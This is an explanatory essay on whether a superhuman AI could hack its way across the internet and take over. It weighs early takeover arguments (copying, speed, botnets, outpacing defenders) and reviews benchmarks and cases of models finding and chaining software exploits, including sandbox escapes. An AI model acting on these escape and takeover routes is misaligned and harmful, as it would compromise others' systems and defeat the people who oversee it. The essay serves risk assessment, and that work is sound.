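If a machine is as good as a human hacker, making it faster or running more copies should make it better. Sotala noted that a mind running only 10% faster than a human's would gain more than a month of thinking time every year. Copying seemed even more powerful, and he cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that workers who could be copied might quickly dominate large parts of the economy.

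The main objection appears in Sotala's own paper. Some work has to happen in sequence, and extra workers can't speed that part up. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, says that if a fraction f of a task can be divided among n processors, the task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Take n to be 12,000, Sotala's estimate of how many copies an AI could run on stolen computers:

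| Share of the work that copies can divide | How much faster 12,000 copies finish |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | about 10 times |
| 99% | about 99 times |
| 99.9% | about 920 times |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, nearly all of the 12,000 copies are wasted. Sotala added that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. This seems right for part of hacking, since each copy can search a different program with little need to communicate. But an intruder inside a single network may have to wait until Monday for an administrator to log in, and running more copies doesn't shorten that wait.

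Copies also tend to share blind spots, so copying helps most when failures are due to chance. If each attempt to find a flaw has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. But if the first copy fails because it doesn't understand how the program works, the other 299 may fail for the same reason.

The philosopher John Danaher discussed Sotala's paper in a commentary published by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. He thought the list of advantages made a reasonably strong case, but that somebody still had to show they were the right kind to produce an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe. He also questioned whether copies would cooperate perfectly, since even ants in a colony don't, and some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

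### One opening is enough

Rescorla's paper describes an argument by Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, that many hard-to-find flaws favour the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding all of them. If a system has 500 flaws and its defenders are 99% likely to fix each one, the chance that they fix them all is 0.7%. An attacker can therefore succeed without being cleverer than the defenders, by looking in a place they missed.

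The conclusion depends on how many flaws there are. With five flaws instead of 500, the same defenders would have a 95% chance of closing every opening. So the saying that an attacker needs only one opening isn't a fully separate reason to expect easy hacking, because much of its support comes from assuming that flaws are numerous.

The argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once also applies only to getting in. Once inside a network, an intruder may need to take dozens of actions, any of which could set off an alarm. Defenders need to catch only one of them, provided that somebody is watching and responds. If there are 20 actions and each has a 10% chance of alerting somebody, the intruder stays unnoticed only about 12% of the time.

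Defenders can sometimes close many openings at once. In one online thread, a sceptic disputed the idea that the smarter side always wins in computer security. He argued that a correct program stays correct however intelligent the attacker is, and that researchers had already built operating systems and compilers that they could prove correct. Someone replied that such security is possible in principle but unlikely to become reliable in practice soon, not least because careless users launch harmful programs themselves. Saxe objects that a proof only shows that a program matches its specification, which may not be what its users needed.

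### Would the defenders stand still?

The early writers gave less support for the assumption that defenders wouldn't improve than for any of their others. In the argument over Muehlhauser's remark, one of his supporters said that only a major change in computer security could stop a superhuman machine from spreading, and that expecting the status quo to continue was hardly an extreme view. That's reasonable for a forecast a few years ahead. But Muehlhauser thought superhuman AI would most likely arrive around 2060, and it would be strange if AI advanced that far over those decades while computer security didn't improve.

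The sceptic who trusted in correct programs thought instead that people with narrower AI tools and proof systems could build secure networks before any general AI became dangerous. He was willing to bet that within ten years, most systems would be safe from remote exploits that didn't involve a user's mistake. Ten years have passed, and he seems to have been wrong, given how many of the breaches in Verizon's latest study began with an exploited vulnerability. He was right that defenders would get AI tools, as Mozilla's use of Mythos shows, but those tools haven't brought the security he expected in the time he predicted.

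Hanson raised a deeper objection in a long public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that technology mostly advances through many small improvements, which spread between organisations as people trade and copy one another. He therefore thought one machine was unlikely to leap far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky expected a single machine's abilities to jump within weeks or hours.

Whether defenders would be outclassed depends largely on whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right, although they weren't arguing about hacking. If Hanson was right, an AI attacker will usually meet defenders whose AI is nearly as good, whereas on Yudkowsky's view the defenders could have excellent tools by ordinary standards and still be hopelessly behind. Even on Hanson's view, better tools for engineers don't automatically make help desk staff harder to fool.

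### Could even the NSA be everywhere at once?

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who had interviewed AI researchers about the risks of their work, quoted "everywhere moments later" as an extreme view. He objected mainly to the word "moments".

Kruel's opponents said that petty criminals working alone already ran large botnets, and that researchers had shown some people would run an unknown program for a few pennies. They argued that an AI would only be doing what ordinary humans did routinely. Kruel accepted that his doubts came partly from not knowing much about computer security.

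He then asked whether stolen computers could supply enough power. Rendering the film *Avatar* had taken 35,000 processor cores and 104 terabytes of memory. One opponent calculated that about 52,000 ordinary PCs could have done it at half capacity, and counted 22 known botnets that were big enough. This was a good answer for rendering, which divides easily into separate pieces, but running a mind might not divide as easily.

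Kruel's best argument compared the AI with the US National Security Agency, which has expert staff, a store of secret exploits and agents in the physical world. He didn't believe the agency could have a program running everywhere moments after the president asked for one. Giving the agency ten years would allow for a superintelligence's faster thinking, but the AI would still lack the agency's data and people. He conceded that a takeover within days might be possible.

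Some replied that the agency could seize most connected computers in a few minutes if it had done the slow work of preparing the right exploits beforehand and didn't mind being noticed. Another participant agreed that the agency might manage this, but thought it "bogus" to assume that an AI could reproduce years of such preparation in moments just because it was superhuman.

So the argument came down to what the AI could prepare before anyone connected it. Kruel asked his opponents how, if they were uploaded to an alien computer, they would find flaws in software they didn't know existed, even with a billion years to think. They answered that an AI on Earth could study the software it ran on, some of which everyone else would be using too. This is a fair reply, but it covers only the software that the AI can see. "Everywhere" includes a great many kinds of machine, and one sceptic pointed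 out that a flaw in Windows doesn't give access to a router made by another company.

Muehlhauser's supporters made the stronger case that an AI with a stock of exploits could quickly take control of many computers. But they didn't refute Kruel's doubts that an AI could do this in moments, starting from nothing. An attacker would need many different openings to get in everywhere, because each one works only on some computers.

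### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. The elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't control what mice do.

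Some readers of the guide thought that human power came mainly from language, writing and other ways of accumulating knowledge, and that intelligence alone therefore achieves little. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that Stone Age people had spread across the planet while chimpanzees hadn't, which suggests that intelligence was already useful before writing or cities.

A sceptic in another online thread made a similar case with a thought experiment. If a hundred leading scientists and military strategists were sent back in time with machine guns to fight the Roman Empire, they would probably run out of ammunition before Rome ran out of soldiers. Someone replied by proposing to send healers, engineers, diplomats and the founders of a new religion instead, who could turn Rome's allies against it. The sceptic called this swapping technological magic for social magic.

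Davis's objection seems weaker against hacking than against world takeover. An AI can study a copy of a program on its own computer, test its ideas thousands of times and learn at once whether they work. It can find a flaw without ammunition or allies. But to get much further, it may need passwords, inside knowledge or somebody's trust, and cleverness is less of a substitute for those.

### What can tests on today's systems show?

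Some of these premises are about software and the people who look after it, so researchers can study them without a superintelligence. They can run increasingly strong models over the same unchanged code and see whether the models stop finding new flaws. They can also measure how often an intruder with one working exploit reaches its goal, and how quickly defenders find and fix flaws. As with Irregular's challenges, though, a failed search is hard to interpret.

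Researchers can also test the benefits of speed and copying by giving a task to one agent and then to a thousand, and comparing the results with what Amdahl's law predicts. The law would apply to a superintelligence too, but a better mind might find a way to divide work that current agents have to do in sequence. Tests of today's models are less informative about the codic cortex. If those models keep finding only what a good human could, we learn little about a machine with a part of its mind designed for code.

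A limited model's successes are therefore better evidence of what a far more capable one could do than its failures are. If the limited model can break into a company, the stronger one presumably could too, and it might also succeed where the limited model fails. GPT-6 Astra's weaker results in evasion, for example, are weak evidence about what Bostrom's AI would do after an intelligence explosion.

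This makes the boldest early claims weak as predictions, because almost no disappointing result can count against them. A supporter can always answer that the next machine will be smarter, and today's evidence can't show what such a machine would achieve in its first minutes online. Some objections don't depend on how smart the machine is. A network connection carries only so much data a second, and no machine can use the internet to reach a computer that isn't connected to anything.

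## How good have AI systems become at finding vulnerabilities?

Computers could find flaws in software long before language models could read code. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament for machines, in Las Vegas. More than 100 teams had entered, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and seven reached the final. Each team's program had to find and patch flaws in its own software while looking for weaknesses in its opponents', with no human help. The organisers had written the software for the contest and hidden flaws in it, so it was new to every program.

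Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that the winner, Mayhem, used a technique called symbolic execution. The machine treats a program's input as an unknown, as in algebra, rather than running the program on one particular input. It then works out what the input would have to be for the program to follow a given path. If that path leads to a crash, the solution is an input that causes the crash. The method is precise but takes a lot of computation, because each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of paths, so thirty decisions can produce about a billion paths.

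The machines did well on the contest's software. Six of the seven patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a notorious worm from 2003, and TechBeacon reports that the runner-up, Xandra, found a bug the designers hadn't known about. Mayhem then competed against some of the world's best human hackers and finished last. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, had said in a statement published by DARPA (2016) that any other finish would be shocking.

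Automated search for vulnerabilities in real software mostly meant fuzzing, which feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym* that Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects since 2016. To be worth using, language models therefore had to find flaws that fuzzing missed.

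### The first finds by language models

In early trials, Mozilla's engineers asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky parts of Firefox and point out vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the trials showed some promise but produced too many false alarms for large-scale use.

Google had the first well-known success with Big Sleep, an agent that could browse code and run programs in a debugger. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine. They gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the changes hadn't fixed. This is easier than searching from scratch, because there are often similar bugs near a known one.

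The agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory error in SQLite. SQLite used −1 as a marker in a field that otherwise held column numbers, and one function treated the marker as an ordinary number. The developers fixed the error the day they heard about it, in October 2024, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

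The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time, but they thought a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. They did not say how many searches found nothing, so the result shows that a model could find such a flaw but not how often it would. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reports a second find in July 2025. This flaw was already in released versions, and Google said it had caught the flaw before attackers could use it.

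### Heelan's hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) counted the failures as well as the successes. He tested OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw he had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, told it what type of flaw to look for, and asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. The model could read the code but not run it. He made the same request 100 times.

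By his count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised 28 false alarms. These add up to 102 rather than 100, so he may have miscounted slightly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

A hit rate of 8% is more useful than it sounds, because another run costs little. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds the flaw is

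1 − 0.92^n,

which reaches 90% at 28 runs. By then, though, the researcher will have about two correct reports and eight false ones, and will have to work out which are which.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the original flaw only once in 100 runs. But one of its other reports described a similar, real flaw that he hadn't known about. He estimated that this experiment produced about one useful report for every 50 that were noise. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw had also noted that the obvious fix, which Heelan himself had proposed, wasn't enough. He concluded that models wouldn't replace expert researchers soon but could already make them much more productive.

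### CyberGym and its harder successor

CyberGym made this kind of test possible on a large scale. Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects and that developers had since fixed. In the main test, the agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the old version but not the fixed one, which makes it very likely that the agent has triggered the right flaw.

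In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, 17.9%. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when the researchers let it reason at length before acting. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The main scores therefore measured how well models could reproduce known flaws, which is easier than discovering them.

In 759 of the agents' wrong answers, the input crashed the version that was supposed to be fixed. Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the latest versions of the programs, found that 35 still caused crashes, and traced those crashes to nine unknown flaws that had existed for at least 969 days on average. They then let GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search current versions of 431 projects with no description of what to look for. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found.

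*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym by late 2025, but gives no score. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder version that gives the agent no description of the flaw. The agent has to find a flaw in a project that typically has over 600,000 lines of code, prove it with a crash, and fix it without breaking anything else. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

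| Model | Found a flaw and proved it | Also repaired it successfully | The repair fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Late 2025 (615 tasks)* | | | |
| Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| *Early 2026 (920 tasks)* | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

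The two groups of models faced different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. The spending limit also lowered some models' scores. Without it, Opus 4.6 found and proved a flaw in 66.3% of tasks instead of 39.7%. Still, the best score more than doubled within a few months, and most of the improvement was in finding flaws. When Shi and colleagues supplied the flaw and asked the models only to fix it, the best late-2025 model already succeeded 82% of the time, and the best early-2026 model reached 87%.

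Shi and colleagues also checked whether models did better on flaws that had become public before their training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference.

### Plausible reports of flaws that don't exist

CyberGym rejects any answer that doesn't cause a crash, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had no such filter for the bug reports they received. A language model can write a convincing report, with function names and a severity rating, about code that has nothing wrong with it. Mozilla's engineers point out that such reports take little effort to produce but a lot of time and effort to check.

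In the spring of 2026, Mozilla's engineers wrote that only a few months earlier, AI-generated reports to open-source projects had been known mostly as unwanted "slop". The best-known project to suffer from such reports was curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software relies on. The project used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports, but Fort says in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that low-quality reports ended the reward programme.

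Because most code is sound, even a model with a low rate of false alarms can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model that recognises all 10, and wrongly flags just 1% of the others, will produce 10 true reports and about 100 false ones. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend about 11 hours for every real flaw. The model already recognises every flaw, so the maintainers can only save time if it wrongly flags fewer sound functions or if something else checks its reports.

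The solution was to make agents test whether the bugs they suspected were real. Mozilla's system has the model write and run a test case, so it can discard any bug it can't reproduce. For memory errors, a tool called a sanitizer monitors the running program and stops it as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real.

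A real bug isn't always a vulnerability. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 112 had nothing to do with security, and they count 22 as vulnerabilities. Judging a bug's severity is a separate skill, and models have become fairly good at it too. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89%.

This kind of checking works best for memory errors. If a website lets one customer read another's invoices, nothing crashes, so a tester needs to know that the site should have forbidden it. Both versions of CyberGym leave out such flaws, so their scores are little evidence of how well models find them. False reports of memory errors, however, have become a much smaller problem for any project whose reporters run a test, though careless people can still send untested reports.

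### Zero-days by the hundred

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced that the model had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model needed little or no prompting. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's testers gave the model debuggers and fuzzers without instructions for using them, and checked that each flaw was real.

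They then turned to Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. Opus 4.6 reported its first memory flaw after 20 minutes. By the time the staff had checked and submitted it, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025.

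Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview, searched in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure in which the model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest rated, and are given little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a possible vulnerability and runs the program to test the guess. A final copy reviews the reports and discards those that are correct but trivial.

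A thousand of these runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, found the 27-year-old flaw mentioned earlier, which let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw depended on two small mistakes, one of them harmless by itself. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Together, the thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which works out to around $500 each if there were about 40.

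Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that researchers have written whole papers on how to do it. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw, which appears only when a video frame has 65,536 separate sections. Ordinary videos use a handful. A random search would be very unlikely to produce such a frame, but a reader of the code could notice that one counter could grow larger than the table meant to record it. The flaw wasn't especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could turn it into a working attack.

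Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. At the time, outsiders couldn't check most of them, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so it could later prove it already had them.

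Mozilla's figures are better evidence, since they come from the people who had to fix the flaws. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws for Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It rates certain kinds of memory error as high severity without trying to build an exploit, so a flaw with that rating wouldn't necessarily let an attacker take over the browser. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

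AI seems to be superhuman in the number of flaws it finds, but not in their difficulty. Mozilla's comparison with elite human researchers suggests that Mythos Preview is level with the best people at finding difficult flaws. The 271 flaws it found are far more than any individual finds, and roughly as many as Mozilla had fixed from all sources in eleven months of 2025.

Standard tests can no longer measure the newest models well. By July 2026, models were beating new hacking benchmarks within months of publication, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). One security company's founder said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark in four weeks. Irregular's FrontierCyber test can still measure some further improvement, since GPT-6 Astra solved well under half of its challenges.

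### A flaw in the mathematics

All the finds so far were mistakes in code. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on a cryptographic method. The method, HAWK, is used to sign digital documents, and its designers hoped it would resist quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

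It effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery put no users at risk.

The weakness was in HAWK's design, so even a perfect implementation would have had it. Fuzzing couldn't have found it because there was no crash to detect. The model had to find a better method of solving a mathematical problem that specialists had already studied. This shows that the skill extends beyond spotting programming mistakes, though a single case with a researcher involved doesn't show how often a model could do this.

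### Could small models have found the same flaws?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort argued that much of what it achieved didn't require such a powerful model. Fort's company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. AISLE's published findings include 15 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL.

Fort isolated the function containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD, and showed that function to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, just one of the eight worked out the whole problem, even though the prompt hinted at where to look. On a short program that looked vulnerable but wasn't, some small models gave the right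 answer while many larger ones got it wrong.

He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, and that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere would find more bugs than one brilliant detective who had to guess where to look.

Critics replied that Fort had skipped the hardest part. One reader of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. Another critic gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, as would a program that always answered "vulnerable", but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model got both versions right every time.

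In a fairer comparison, the security company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, along with tools and a general request to find vulnerabilities. None of the models found either flaw.

AISLE responded with a system that scans whole codebases. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models running in this system repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, and that the system also found new bugs that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. That tally doesn't show which company's models did more of the work, or how many false alarms people had to discard.

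Fort seems to be right about simple flaws. The FreeBSD flaw was a textbook case of a program copying more data into a space than would fit, and a well-designed system can make up for a weak model by checking every function and filtering the results. This suggests that defenders and attackers who can't get the strongest models can still find many of the easier flaws. Fort's case is weaker for flaws like OpenBSD's, which AISLE didn't claim to have found again by scanning.

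### Are flaws dense after all?

Geer's frog-counting method gives a first estimate of the total number of zero-days in the 431 projects that Wang and colleagues searched. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found, so the estimated total is 7 × 22 ÷ 4, or about 39. That is about one for every 11 projects, which would make flaws very sparse.

Later results make that estimate look far too low. Within a year Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, and Mythos Preview then found thousands across a wider range of software. The projects were different, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two OpenAI models probably missed the same hard flaws, as Schneier's readers had warned human teams would. The figure of 39 is better understood as the number of flaws that 2025 models could find on a limited budget.

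Results from CyberGym-E2E suggest that many of the programs it uses contain more than one or two flaws. Each task has one recorded flaw, but about two thirds of GPT-5.4's successful repairs left that flaw in place and fixed something else. If a program had only one or two flaws, an agent searching without a description would usually find the recorded one. Shi and colleagues caution that one mistake can cause several different crashes, so not every alternative is a separate flaw. The tasks also use old versions of the programs, which may contain many flaws that developers have since fixed.

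Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, of low severity, though curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had expected a long list. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more, and curl is much smaller than a browser or an operating system. It seems that repeated searching can leave few flaws for current models to find in a program of that size. Firefox hasn't reached that point. Mozilla's engineers wrote after their record month that they hadn't found all of its hidden bugs and were still scanning only selected parts of the code.

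Carlini and colleagues came close to the ideal test, in which stronger models search the same unchanged code. They ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the crashes by severity from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels, more than twice as many, even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing these projects for years. Some of the crashes may share a cause, and Opus 4.6 might have caught up with more runs. But at least in spring 2026, well-tested software still had many flaws that a better model could find.

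## How good have they become at turning a vulnerability into a working attack?

Triggering a memory error is often enough to crash a program, but modern systems have protections that stop an attacker from getting much further. Some programs keep a secret value next to sensitive data and shut down if it changes. Operating systems put code and data at random places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. Browsers run the code in web pages inside a sandbox, which has little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who tries to take over a program and runs into one of these protections usually only crashes it.

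A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory or changing it. Carlini and colleagues explain that neither is much use alone while all the protections are on. An attacker may need one flaw to learn where things are in memory, another to change them and a third to leave the sandbox. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that exploitation also takes a different kind of reasoning than finding a flaw. An attacker can spot a missing check by reading the source code, but to exploit it they have to work out exactly what the running program holds in memory.

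Every step of such a chain has to work, so weaknesses at each step compound. An agent that completes each of four steps 30% of the time will finish the whole chain in fewer than 1% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 90% of the time will finish it in 66%. A model can therefore get steadily better at each step and still almost never produce a working attack.

Many website flaws need no chain. An attacker who finds a page that exposes private data has little more to do than read it. This difference explains why early tests, which mostly used websites, gave such different results from later tests on browsers and operating systems.

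### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities, mostly in web software. The agent was only 91 lines of code and could browse websites, run commands and search the web. When given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none.

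About 40% of attempts succeeded, and each attempt cost $3.52, so each success cost $8.80 on average. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need half an hour and cost $25.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15. Critics objected that its success depended largely on the descriptions and public write-ups. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so it can't simply have recalled the attacks from training. But write-ups of known flaws sometimes include a working example, which the agent could have found online, and Fang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with web search switched off.

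The results without descriptions partly support the critics. GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The agent seems to have learned more from the descriptions than where to look. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 had much exploitation skill of its own, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because real attackers can also read descriptions and search the web.

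Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability was harder than exploiting it. That was probably true of websites in 2024, but two years later Anthropic's researchers found that vulnerabilities in a browser were harder to exploit than to find.

### From puzzles to real websites

Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles released in 2024, tests exploitation along with other skills. The best models at the time, working without hints, solved no puzzle that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. They could manage short tasks but failed at those that needed sustained work.

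Models have since passed that limit. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2025, Claude's success rate on Cybench had doubled in six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GPT-5 at 73.5% in late 2025. Lin and colleagues had measured less than 50% for the same model in their scaffolds, so much of the difference between published scores may come from the testers' setups.

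CVE-Bench (2025) tested agents on known flaws in real web applications. The best agents exploited at most 13% of them, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). That is so far below GPT-4's 87% on the earlier test that the 15 flaws in that test were probably fairly easy. By late 2025, CAISI had measured GPT-5 at 65.6% on CVE-Bench, about five times the original best.

BountyBench (2025) confirmed that finding flaws in this kind of software was harder than exploiting them. In the original tests, the best agent exploited about two thirds of the flaws when given descriptions of them, but no agent found more than about one in eight without help.

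Public tests of exploitation, like the standard tests of discovery, no longer tell the strongest models apart. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic could find no public test of exploitation hard enough for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's own test used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and steal its money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose real exploits became known after the models' training data ended. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview stole from all 12 and took a total of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

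Models still do much worse on websites when they can't see the source code. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents on 100 private web targets, without code or hints, and counts a target as solved only if the agent completes all four stages of an attack. In late November 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The top five didn't include the strongest closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best AI could probably do better. Still, the score is far below those on older web tests, in which the agent usually knew what it was looking for.

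### Two exploits, then 181

The clearest comparison between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities comes from Firefox. After Opus 4.6 found 22 there, Ben Asher and colleagues asked it to exploit the bugs it had reported. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker might. They made several hundred attempts, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits.

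Even those two worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including its sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. They thought this gave defenders an advantage, but warned in March 2026 that the advantage was unlikely to last very long.

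About a month later, in April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and had gained partial control in 29 more attempts. By then Anthropic had turned the experiment into a fixed test. According to *Firefox 147*, a description of that test, the model starts with 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered and works on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each category, or 250 in all, so it produced a working exploit 72% of the time.

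Whichever crash it started from, Mythos Preview nearly always settled on the same two bugs as the most promising, so the 181 exploits don't represent 181 different flaws. The result shows that the model could recognise a promising bug and exploit it reliably, not that it could exploit almost any bug. The test again ran without the sandbox. Opus 4.6's two successes came from less formal trials, so the exact ratio between the models means little. Still, a rise from below 1% to 72% is too large for differences in the setup to explain.

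Mythos Preview also succeeded against systems with all their protections on. In one case it combined four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox. In nearly a dozen others, it combined two to four vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so that a user with an ordinary account could take full control of the machine. The model wrote some exploits in hours that expert penetration testers told Anthropic would have taken them weeks.

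Using the model didn't require security expertise either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way into a system and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

Some of these successes were easier than they sound. Mythos Preview exploited the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw without help, whereas Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance, but the usual protections didn't cover that code. The model also failed against some hard targets. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because the kernel's layers of protection stopped it.

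### How much do the protections still help?

ExploitGym, from some of the researchers who built CyberGym, measures this on a larger scale, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel and in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the main protections off, then turned them on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

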